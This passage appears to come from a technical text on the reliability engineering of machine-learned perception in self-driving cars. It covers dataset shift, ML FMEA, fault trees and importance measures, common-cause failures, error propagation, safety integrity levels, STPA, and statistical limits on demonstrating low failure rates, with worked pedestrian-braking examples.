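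Even without a gap, the conditions can change after training, which engineers call dataset shift. It takes several forms, and the formula for the probability of a miss, p = Σ w(x) · f(x), helps to tell them apart:

- In covariate shift, the inputs become more or less frequent, so w changes. For example, a car trained mostly on daytime images now drives mostly at night. Smith and colleagues class their dark-clothed pedestrian as a special form of covariate shift.
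- In prior shift, the frequency of the right answers changes, for example when pedestrians are more common near a school than they were in the training data. This also changes w.
- In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. If a new rule requires cars to treat people on electric scooters as vehicles, a detector that calls them pedestrians is now wrong, so f changes although the detector has not.

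Smith and colleagues define concept shift more broadly, as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which, taken literally, also includes covariate and prior shift. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because training on more images with the old labels might correct a covariate shift but would make a concept shift worse.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but has no necessary connection with the right answer. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, a pedestrian detector may learn to rely partly on the stripes. It then does well on test images from the same streets, where the pattern also holds, but badly on people who cross elsewhere. Engineers can test for this by editing the stripes out of an image and leaving the person in. If the detector no longer finds the person, it was relying on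 the stripes.

Label errors harm both training and testing. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in a grey coat in a training image, the detector is trained to treat that pedestrian as background. If the same mistake occurs in the test data, the test counts missing the pedestrian as correct and detecting the pedestrian as a false positive. Annotators are most likely to overlook pedestrians who are hard to see, so the test is least reliable for the cases a safety engineer most wants to know about.

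Miscalibration means that confidence scores do not match how often the answers are right. Of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9, a well-calibrated detector gets about 900 right. Prior shift alone can cause miscalibration. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 99 percent of the image patches that contain one and in 1 percent of those that do not. In a city centre where 1 patch in 10 contains a pedestrian, about 92 percent of its reports are right. On a country road where 1 patch in 100 contains one, only half are right, so a score of 0.92 learned in the city is much too high. Even a well-calibrated detector makes confident errors, since about one in a hundred of its answers with a score of 0.99 should be wrong.

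Unlike these other causes, adversarial inputs are deliberate. An attacker looks for a small change, such as a sticker on a road sign, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered liver scans of Mercolli and colleagues showed how small such a change can be. A failure rate measured on ordinary test data is a poor estimate of this risk, because the attacker searches for inputs where f is 1 instead of drawing them at random from w.

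### Failures of the process

Several of these causes go back to decisions that people made during development, such as when to collect images. Manufacturers already have a version of FMEA for the steps by which they make a product, called process FMEA. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, apply it to machine learning and treat the trained model as the output of the process. They come from Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving lorries, and TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. Their process has eleven steps, listed here with one of the potential failures they give for each:

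| Step | Potential failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request leaves out data that the model needs |
| 2. Collect data | The data do not match the request |
| 3. Ingest data | Delays leave the model with outdated information |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias |
| 6. Train model | The model fits the training data too closely or too loosely |
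| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant features reduce accuracy |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure of performance |
| 9. Deploy model | The team cannot go back to an earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | The test set does not represent real conditions |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Nobody notices that performance is drifting |

Each failure comes with a possible remedy. For example, if a model might learn something wrong after release, the remedy is not to let it learn in operation. Machine-learning experts typically know the remedies already, as Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge, but tend to apply them in response to poor performance. The steps put deployment before validation, which calls for some caution in a safety-critical product. A team would have to treat step 9 as deployment to test vehicles, or also validate the model before that step.

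The worksheet keeps most columns of a process FMEA, including severity, occurrence, detection, the effect on the higher-level system and the person responsible for each action. It also keeps the risk priority number, which AIAG and VDA had dropped in 2019. Schmitt and colleagues changed four columns and filled them in beforehand. The process step became a pipeline step, and the failure mode became a failure mode of the machine-learning model. The column for potential effects of failure became one for causes in the pipeline, and current controls became best practices. One row for step 5 reads:

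| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode of the model | Insufficient data processing |
| Cause in the pipeline | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases |
| Best practice or control | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
| Severity, occurrence, detection and RPN | For the team to rate |
| Effect on the system, recommended actions, owner | For the team to fill in |

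Missing values could reduce the share of night images in the camera detector's data. Suppose engineers have 90,000 day images and 10,000 night images, and their cleaning program deletes every image without a light-meter reading. If the reading is missing from 2 percent of the day images and 40 percent of the night images, 88,200 day images and 6,000 night images remain. The share of night images falls from 10 percent to 6.4 percent. A standard cleaning procedure would help only if it required somebody to check which images the program deletes, since a team could otherwise apply the same bad rule every time.

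The template lists "insufficient data processing" in a column for model failures, but it is a failure of the process, so the template partly blurs the distinction that Pai drew. A team could fix this by entering "misses pedestrians at night" as the failure mode and listing the processing problem as a cause. Some of the remedies are also weak. For inadequate feature engineering, in which engineers give the model poorly chosen inputs, the template recommends documenting all transformations, which helps somebody trace the mistake later but does not correct it. The paper's remedy for a badly chosen algorithm is to tune its settings automatically. The accompanying slides more sensibly recommend comparing several models.

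Schmitt and colleagues present the method as one part of a wider safety case and planned to demonstrate its benefits on an applied example in a separate publication. Their paper offers a checklist of plausible failures but no evidence that teams who use it build safer models.

Schmitt and colleagues developed their method because they found that standards call for such an analysis without explaining how to do it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, includes FMEA "at the process level" among its methods but, they say, gives little guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply engineering rigour and best practice throughout the pipeline. As they read them, neither document prescribes a specific technique, so two teams could follow the same document and still analyse different failures.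 Their account of ISO/PAS 8800 may not match the published text, because they wrote while ISO was still drafting it. They also had an interest in finding a gap, since they were proposing a method to fill it.

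## Which components are critical to the system

An FMEA worksheet gives each failure its own row, which works badly for components that back each other up. In the braking example, the criticality numbers over 1,000 demands were 0.5 for the camera detector's misses, 0.1 for the software and 0.01 for the brakes. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the radar's misses, so the rows add up to 1.11 expected losses. The correct total is 0.61, because the camera and radar rows count the same accidents. To rank components with backups, analysts need a method that starts from the accident and identifies which failures must coincide to cause it.

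### The fault tree of the braking system

A fault tree works down from one system failure to the component failures behind it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above. Under an AND gate, all of them must occur together. The braking system needs one gate of each kind:

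- Car does not brake for the pedestrian (OR)
  - Neither sensor finds the pedestrian (AND)
    - Camera detector misses the pedestrian
    - Radar misses the pedestrian
  - Decision software gives no command
  - Brakes do not slow the car

A cut set is a set of component failures that together cause the system failure. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. A missed detection by both sensors combined with a brake failure is a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the brake failure causes the system failure on its own. The braking system has three minimal cut sets: {camera detector, radar}, {decision software} and {brakes}. Engineers can see from this list, without knowing probabilities, that the software and the brakes are single points of failure.

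If the components fail independently, the probability that both sensors miss is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. Adding up the minimal cut sets gives

P(system fails) ≈ 0.0005 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00061

The sum is slightly too high, because it counts a demand twice if two cut sets occur on it. The exact figure is 0.00060994. The car therefore fails to brake on about 61 of 100,000 demands, and on 50 of those both sensors miss the pedestrian.

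### Three measures of importance

Engineers use several importance measures to rank the components in a fault tree. Three common ones are:

- Birnbaum importance is the probability that the system fails if the component fails, minus the probability that it fails if the component works.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the system's failure probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the component.
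- Risk achievement worth is the probability that the system fails if the component has certainly failed, divided by the system's ordinary failure probability.

If the camera detector misses every pedestrian, the system fails whenever the radar misses or the software or brakes fail, which has a probability of about 0.0501. If the detector never misses, only the software and the brakes can cause a failure, and the probability is 0.00011. The detector's Birnbaum importance is the difference, about 0.05. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.0005 / 0.00061, or 0.82, and its risk achievement worth is 0.0501 / 0.00061, or 82.

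| Component | Failure probability per demand | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 82 |
| Radar | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Decision software | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| Brakes | 0.00001 | 1.0 | 0.016 | 1,600 |

The Fussell-Vesely column adds up to more than 1 because the two sensors share a cut set.

The sensors rank first by Fussell-Vesely importance and last by risk achievement worth. The rankings differ because Fussell-Vesely importance depends on how often a component contributes to system failures today, while risk achievement worth depends only on what would happen if the component failed, however unlikely that is. The software rarely fails, so perfecting it would prevent only 16 percent of system failures. But it has no backup, so the car would never brake if the software stopped working.

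An engineer with money for one improvement should therefore compare components by Fussell-Vesely importance. Halving the camera detector's miss rate would cut the system's failure probability from 0.00061 to 0.00036. Halving the radar's would have the same effect, so the choice between them depends on cost. Halving the software's failure probability would reduce the system's only to 0.00056. Engineers need to recalculate the ranking after each improvement. For example, halving both miss rates would raise the software's Fussell-Vesely importance from 0.16 to 0.43, even though the software itself had not changed.

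Risk achievement worth is the better guide to what needs protection, for example through inspections or strict control of software updates. It also helps in deciding whether a car may stay on the road with a known defect. The braking system fails on about 1 demand in 20 when mud covers the camera, but on about 1 in 100 when the radar is broken, because the camera is the better sensor.

Birnbaum importance measures the effect of a small absolute change in a component's failure probability. Lowering the camera detector's miss probability by 0.001 prevents 5 system failures in 100,000 demands, and lowering the radar's by the same amount prevents 1. The measure can mislead an engineer who forgets how much room each component has for improvement. It ranks the software far above the sensors, but the software's failure probability is only 0.0001, so it can't be lowered by 0.001.

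### When the sensors fail together

All of these figures assume that the radar's chance of missing a pedestrian is the same whether or not the camera detector misses that pedestrian. Suppose instead that the radar misses 20 percent of the pedestrians the camera detector misses, while each sensor's overall miss rate stays the same. The probability that both miss becomes 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, and the system's failure probability rises to about 0.0021, about 3.5 times the earlier figure.

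A dependence of this size can arise without either sensor affecting the other. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 demands are hard, because a parked van half hides the pedestrian, and that the sensors miss independently within each group:

| Demands | Number | Camera detector misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) | 200 |
| Easy | 90,000 | 0 | 3,000 (3.3%) | 0 |
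| All | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) | 200 |

The totals for each sensor match the original example, but the two sensors miss together on 200 demands instead of 50. An analyst who multiplies the two averages assumes that demands that are hard for one sensor are no harder than usual for the other.

Testing the sensors separately would not show how often they miss the same pedestrian. With miss rates of 1 and 5 percent, they might never miss the same one, or the radar might miss every pedestrian the camera detector misses. The system's failure probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.00011 to about 0.0101, which is roughly 90 times higher. To narrow this range, engineers have to run both sensors on the same demands and count the joint misses.

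Dependence also changes the importance measures. With the 20 percent figure, the sensors' Fussell-Vesely importance rises to 0.95 and the software's falls to 0.05. The software's risk achievement worth drops from about 1,600 to about 470, but only because the system is more likely to fail to begin with. Protecting the software matters no less, since its failure still stops all braking.

Engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. In conventional hardware the reason might be a flood or a maintenance mistake that affects two pumps. Learned components have causes of their own:

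- Shared data. Two detectors trained on the same summer images may both be poor at recognising people in winter coats, even if different teams built them. Mistakes in shared labels also affect both.
- Shared sensors. Two networks that read the same camera both lose the pedestrian when sunlight blinds it. Two identical copies of one network that receive the same image give no redundancy at all against wrong answers, since they make the same mistakes.
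- Shared hard conditions. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, but the parked van is in the way of both.

Different sensors and separately collected data reduce the first two causes. They help less with the third, because the difficulty comes from the street itself. A component that monitors a detector for errors can share all three causes with the detector, which limits how much the monitor lowers the risk.

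AI agents can also fail together. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to do so. They advise against multiplying component reliabilities in such systems unless there is support for conditional independence, meaning independence once the circumstances are known. Even then, analysts have to multiply within each set of circumstances before averaging. In the parked van example, multiplying the overall averages would give 50 joint misses instead of 200.

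### Errors that spread from one component to the next

One component's error can also cause another's. For example, rain on a lens can distort an image so that the detector misses a car, which leaves the component that should locate the car with nothing to locate. *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) modelled such chains with data from a simulated car.

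*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), an overview of data sets for reliability research, describes the set-up. One module detects objects in two dimensions and another in three, using cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They work in parallel, and a localization module combines their results to locate each object. The researchers injected errors into both detection modules at chosen times and probabilities, and recorded when each of the three modules failed. They ran seven 20-second scenarios. One had clear weather, three had snow, rain or fog throughout, and the other three had intermittent bad weather, with errors injected only in the last 10 seconds.

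Their model describes each module by an intensity, the expected number of errors per unit of time at a given moment. A module's intensity is the sum of a baseline, for errors of its own, and a triggering intensity, for errors passed on by other modules. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, had earlier used this form for a single chain:

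λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ M · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ₀ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all earlier errors in the preceding stage, at times tᵢ. M is the average number of further errors each one triggers, and ω sets how quickly its influence fades.

The record does not show whether an error arose in the module itself or propagated from an earlier stage, so the model can only give a probability. Suppose the module's baseline is 0.5 errors per unit of time, M and ω are both 0.3, and a single error has just occurred in the preceding stage. The triggering intensity is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If the module fails at that moment, the probability that the earlier error caused the failure is 0.09 / (0.5 + 0.09), or about 15 percent.

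These values come from a test on artificial data in the group's follow-up paper, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two modules, each with 0.2 errors per unit of time, fed a third with a baseline of 0.5 and an M of 0.3. In the long run the third module should make 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62, errors per unit of time, of which about 19 percent come from the other two. This percentage serves much the same purpose as Fussell-Vesely importance, since perfecting both earlier modules would remove at most that share of the third module's errors. With enough data, the fitting method recovered the true values fairly well, with average estimates of 0.48 for the baseline and just under 0.3 for M.

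In the 2024 study, the model predicted the number of errors more accurately than independent Poisson models, which treat each module's errors as unrelated to the others'. In the 2022 paper, faulty camera images caused missed detections. Accounting for error propagation cut the average prediction error, compared with a Poisson model, by 15.3 percent for distorted images, 53.5 percent for noisy images and 34.2 percent for damaged images over thirty repetitions.

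In the follow-up's simulated 200-second drives, the propagation model was clearly better than its rivals only when bad weather came and went; when the weather stayed the same, they were about equally accurate. In the runs with changing weather, the researchers injected errors from second 50 to 100 and from second 150 to 200, fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the last 20. A model with a constant error rate averages over 80 seconds of bad weather and 100 of good, then predicts a stretch that is entirely bad. If errors occurred only during the bad weather, it would predict fewer than half of them. None of the rival models had the weather as an input, and one that did might have closed much of the gap. The comparison is therefore good evidence against treating the modules as unconnected, but weaker evidence that errors need to be traced from module to module.

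The same experiment contains a common cause. To imitate real weather, the researchers set these probabilities of injecting an error:

| Module | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional detection | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Three-dimensional detection | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If the four kinds of weather were equally frequent, the averages would be 0.39 and 0.34, and their product 0.13. Multiplying within each kind of weather and then averaging gives 0.18, about 40 percent more joint errors. The model still assumes that parallel modules fail independently once the weather is known, and that each module's own error rate is constant. The researchers justify the second assumption by the strict standards car makers must meet, but it is a strong one for a detector whose misses depend on clothing and street lighting. All three papers rely on simulated errors, so they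 test a way of analysing failures and give no failure rates for real cars.

### Severity and required rigour

Importance measures treat all system failures alike. Safety standards instead start from the severity of a failure and use it to set how rigorously engineers must develop each component.

For cars, ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Analysts rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Only a hazard with the worst rating on all three gets ASIL D. Each step down on any rating lowers the level by one, and below ASIL A ordinary quality management is enough. For example, if the car brakes hard on a motorway with nobody in its way, analysts might give the hazard the worst rating for severity and exposure, but the second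 worst for controllability because some drivers behind will manage to stop. The hazard then gets ASIL C. A missed pedestrian may get a lower level because an attentive driver can still brake, so the rating depends on the driver, even though the analysts had left the driver outside the boundary of their worksheet.

Aviation uses five development assurance levels, based on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. One additional requirement at level A is that tests must show that each condition in the program's decisions can change the outcome on its own.

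In both industries, the level assigned to a piece of software determines how much work goes into preventing and finding mistakes, and is not a measured probability of failure. Much of that work is of little use for a learned component. A neural network's program is mostly multiplications and additions with few branches, so a handful of test images could achieve full code coverage while revealing almost nothing about which pedestrians the network misses. Engineers also cannot trace the network's parameters back to written requirements.

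Designers therefore often try to arrange the system so that the highest level, with its most demanding requirements, applies to something other than the learned components. Suppose the car must never slow by more than 10 kilometres per hour because of an object that only the camera detector has reported. A short conventional program between the detector and the brakes can enforce this limit whatever the detector reports. The high level then applies to that program, which engineers can test thoroughly, and the detector can have a lower level for false braking.

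This does not work for missed pedestrians, because the program has nothing to limit when there is no detection, so the designers need a second way of finding the pedestrian. ISO 26262 allows them to split a requirement between two components and develop each to a lower level, for example two at ASIL B in place of one at ASIL D, but only if the two are sufficiently independent. Their independence is hard to defend if the second component is a radar that misses 20 percent of the pedestrians the camera detector misses.

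Protecting against one hazard can also worsen another. If the designers allow braking only when both sensors report a pedestrian, false braking becomes rarer. But the fault tree changes, because a miss by either sensor is now enough to cause a failure. If the sensors' misses are independent, the probability that at least one misses is 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.0005, or 0.0595, and the system fails on about 6 percent of demands. That is almost a hundred times as often as in the original design, which uses the same components.

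### Accidents without a component failure

Suppose the car detects a pedestrian and starts to brake. The jolt startles the driver, who accidentally presses the accelerator. As its specification requires, the decision software treats this as a sign that the driver wants to take over and releases the brakes. The car hits the pedestrian, even though the detector, the radar, the software and the brakes all worked as designed.

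System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding accidents like this. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, then draw who or what controls what, including the people. In the braking system, the driver and the decision software both control the brakes, and each acts on an incomplete picture of the road and of the other. For each control action, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe:

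| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the command to brake |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Given when unsafe | The road is empty and a lorry is close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car can no longer stop in time |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the path |

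Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each entry. Some involve a failed component, such as a leaking brake line. In others, such as the startled driver, the cause is how the parts work together, and the remedy is a new requirement. For example, the software might have to ignore the accelerator for the first half second of emergency braking.

An analyst could add "driver presses the accelerator by mistake" to the fault tree, but only after thinking of it, and a tree of component failures does little to prompt that thought. The same is true of the hazard in Smith and colleagues' lane-keeping function, which correctly measures the distance to a marking that is no longer valid. STPA, by contrast, produces scenarios and requirements without probabilities, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on the radar or the software. It also would not have shown that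 a dependence between the sensors raises the failure probability 3.5 times. Because STPA starts from control actions, it has no equivalent of a parts list that analysts can use to check that they have considered every component.

FMEA and STPA may differ less in practice than the theory suggests. Sulaman and co-authors applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. One likely reason is that functional FMEA uses guide words such as "none", "wrong" and "late", which are close to STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action. The comparison also covers only one system, and analysts who know what an earlier analysis found may look for the same things again.

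*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* reaches a different conclusion, but from a different comparison. It evaluates STPA against functional hazard analysis, which lists a system's functions and the effects of each one failing, and concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive systems. Both comparisons assess the analyses themselves, so neither can show whether cars designed with one method have fewer accidents than cars designed with the other.

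## Estimating how reliable a learned component is

A fault tree requires a failure probability for every component, and the probabilities in the braking example are fictitious. For a real camera detector, developers could start from its score on a benchmark, a shared set of labelled images used to compare models, but that score is not the probability the fault tree requires. A detector that finds 99 percent of the pedestrians in a benchmark misses 1 percent of the people labelled in somebody else's images. Its failure probability per demand on the roads where the car will drive may not be 0.01.

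*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan and colleagues) requires any reliability claim to define failure, state the operating conditions and document the evidence. The evidence must include exposure, which is the number of demands, hours or miles over which failures were counted. For the camera detector, a complete claim might be that version 4 fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 on lit city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour, where failure means not reporting a pedestrian in time for the car to stop. The evidence would be 60 failures in 10,000 recorded crossings.

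A benchmark score gives only limited information about how reliable a learned component will be in use. For a pedestrian detector, the test images may come from different streets than the ones where the system will operate, a person 100 metres away may count as much as one 10 metres away, and a correct answer usually counts even if it comes too late.

### From images to demands

Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 10 percent of images, and the car gets five images of a pedestrian before it is too late to stop. If one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, the detector fails on the demand only if it misses the pedestrian in all five images. If the misses were independent, the probability of this would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

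Successive images are not independent, however. They are a tenth of a second apart and show the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp, so a detector that misses her once will probably miss her again. Suppose it always misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and misses each of the others in about 9 percent of images. The miss rate per image is still 10 percent, but the detector fails on about 1 demand in 100, a thousand times as often as it would if the images were independent.

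False braking, by contrast, becomes more likely with every image if a single false object is enough to make the car brake. At one false object per million images, a camera that takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would make the car brake falsely about once every 28 hours of driving. Dependence between errors in successive images makes false braking less frequent, because ten false objects in a row cause one false braking instead of ten. An engineer therefore can't convert errors per image into failures per demand or per hour without knowing how the decision software combines the images.

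Dependence also reduces the amount of evidence in a test. If 50,000 images come from 500 crossings, the test contains about 500 independent demands on the detector. Even 500 is an overestimate if a team filmed all the crossings at one junction on one afternoon.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector faces n independent demands and never fails. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

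(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a detector handles n demands without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is below 3/n. They need about 300 demands without a failure to claim a probability below 0.01, and about 30,000 to claim one below 0.0001, the figure for some reactor protection systems. The 95 percent means that a detector with a failure probability above 3/n would get through n demands without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the detector is good enough.

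The test is hard to pass. A detector that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often still has about a 25 percent chance of failing the test. If the detector fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the engineers need about 47,000 demands to support the same claim.

The derivation also assumes that each kind of demand is as common in the test as in use, that somebody notices every failure, and that the detector doesn't change during the test. If engineers retrain the detector after a miss on demand 20,000, they can't include those 20,000 demands in the new version's total.

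### Where testing runs out

This method cannot verify very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours on average. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system.

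They also converted the requirement into a probability per input. A flight control program that receives 10 inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so if any wrong output counts as a failure, the program must fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

One possible way around this is to extrapolate. Programmers test a program, repair the fault behind each failure and record how the failure rate falls, and a reliability growth model projects the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The faults left after each repair cause failures less often, so they take longer to find. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

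*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies a similar calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

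The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only to a fleet with no failures, and every real fleet has some. If self-driving cars were 20 percent safer than people, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it with 95 percent confidence. The 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months but would need 17 years to cover 11 billion. Much of the evidence would then come from cars already in service, too late to help decide whether to deploy them.

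Neither calculation prevents engineers from showing that a detector fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 or 1 in 1,000, which may be enough if there is a good backup. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

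### Getting more from each test

Crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so measuring a fleet's crash rate takes far fewer miles than measuring its death rate. In a discussion of the RAND report on a system safety mailing list, Peter Bishop read from one of its graphs that about a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers, and 100 cars could drive that in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers, so a million miles on sunny suburban roads would not be enough.

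An operational profile describes how often each kind of demand occurs. It is the w(x) in the formula p = Σ w(x) · f(x), and it lets engineers test different conditions separately. Suppose a tenth of demands come at night. Of 10,000 crossings recorded at random, only about 1,000 would be at night. In a stratified test, engineers instead choose 5,000 crossings by day and 5,000 by night, estimate a miss rate for each, and weight the two rates by 0.9 and 0.1. They learn more about the harder condition, and if the car later moves to a city with more night driving, they can change the weights without a new test. Strict claims still require many demands, however. To show a failure probability below 0.0001 in each of eight conditions, engineers would need 30,000 demands per condition, or 240,000 in total.

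Accelerated testing concentrates on the conditions in which failures are likely. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which are running more cases in a given time, altering the inputs (for example, by injecting errors), and making the surroundings harsher (for example, with bad weather). Acceleration saves test runs but makes the estimate depend more on the operational profile. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 200 pedestrians half hidden by parked vans. If such pedestrians make up 10 percent of all demands, they add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the failure probability. If their share could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, the amount added could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, and more tests with parked vans would not reduce that uncertainty.

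Faster testing alone helped little in Butler and Finelli's case, because flight control software receives inputs continuously. They found that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target if each test took a tenth of a second. Emergency braking is closer to this second system, since a car rarely meets a pedestrian in its path. A computer could replay 30,000 two-second recordings of crossings in about 17 hours. Collecting that many different crossings and labelling them correctly is the difficult part.

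Bayesian methods let engineers combine what they already believe with what they observe. Engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of p, and update it with each result. If the prior treats all values as equally likely, n demands without a failure give almost the same bound as the rule of three. A more favourable prior could count for as much as 20,000 failure-free demands, and then only 10,000 real ones would be needed to support a claim of 0.0001. The prior would supply two thirds of the evidence, so a sceptic could fairly ask the engineers to justify the prior. They could cite the success of an earlier version of the detector, but this is weak support if the new version has different parameters.

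Simulation can produce any number of demands, including ones too dangerous to stage. The National Academies warn that a component trained on simulated data can do worse on real data. Testing in simulation has a related problem. Engineers can use simulated tests to estimate a pedestrian detector's reliability on the road only if it misses simulated pedestrians about as often as real ones. They can compare the two at miss rates of 1 in 100, but at 1 in 10,000 the comparison would need the large real test that the simulation was supposed to replace.

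Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, accelerated tests and scenario tests, but expect uncertainty to remain when self-driving cars go on sale. They therefore suggest pilot studies and rules that regulators can revise as evidence accumulates.

### Estimating each situation separately

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) combines an operational profile with Bayesian updating. The method starts with a list of context dimensions, such as weather and time of day, and treats each combination of their values as a situation. For each situation, it needs an estimate of how often the situation occurs and counts of the component's successes and failures in it. The counts can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real car without influencing it.

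With r successes and s failures in a situation, and no prior reason to expect either, the method gives

estimated probability of success = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. CUBICS calculates an overall estimate by weighting each situation's success probability by how often the situation occurs. If 90 percent of demands had a success probability of 0.65 and the rest had 0.25, the overall estimate would be 0.61.

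The method estimates how often a combination of conditions occurs, such as fog at dawn, by multiplying the frequencies of its parts. This assumes that the dimensions are independent, so it would underestimate the frequency of foggy dawns wherever fog is more common at dawn than at other times of day.

It may also be uncertain which situation the car is in. If the estimated probability of rain is 0.8 and the detector misses somebody, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. This is simple but ignores what the miss implies about the weather. If the detector misses people more often in rain, a miss makes rain more likely, and the fixed split makes the failure rates in the two situations look closer than they are.

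Herd and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, but more uncertain for rare situations. The program always received the true situation as input, so this trial did not test how the method splits evidence.

They then trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and counted how many of the labelled people it found in the validation images:

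| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated probability of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 0.653 does not show the poor result in fog. The weighted overall estimate from CUBICS was also 0.653, as expected if the weights reflect the same images, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large. An engineer could use the table to restrict the car's use in fog or to collect more foggy images first.

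The detector's miss rate of 35 percent is the share of people it missed in single images, not a failure rate per demand. The count includes distant and half-hidden people who may have been in no danger. Herd and colleagues note that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more serious.

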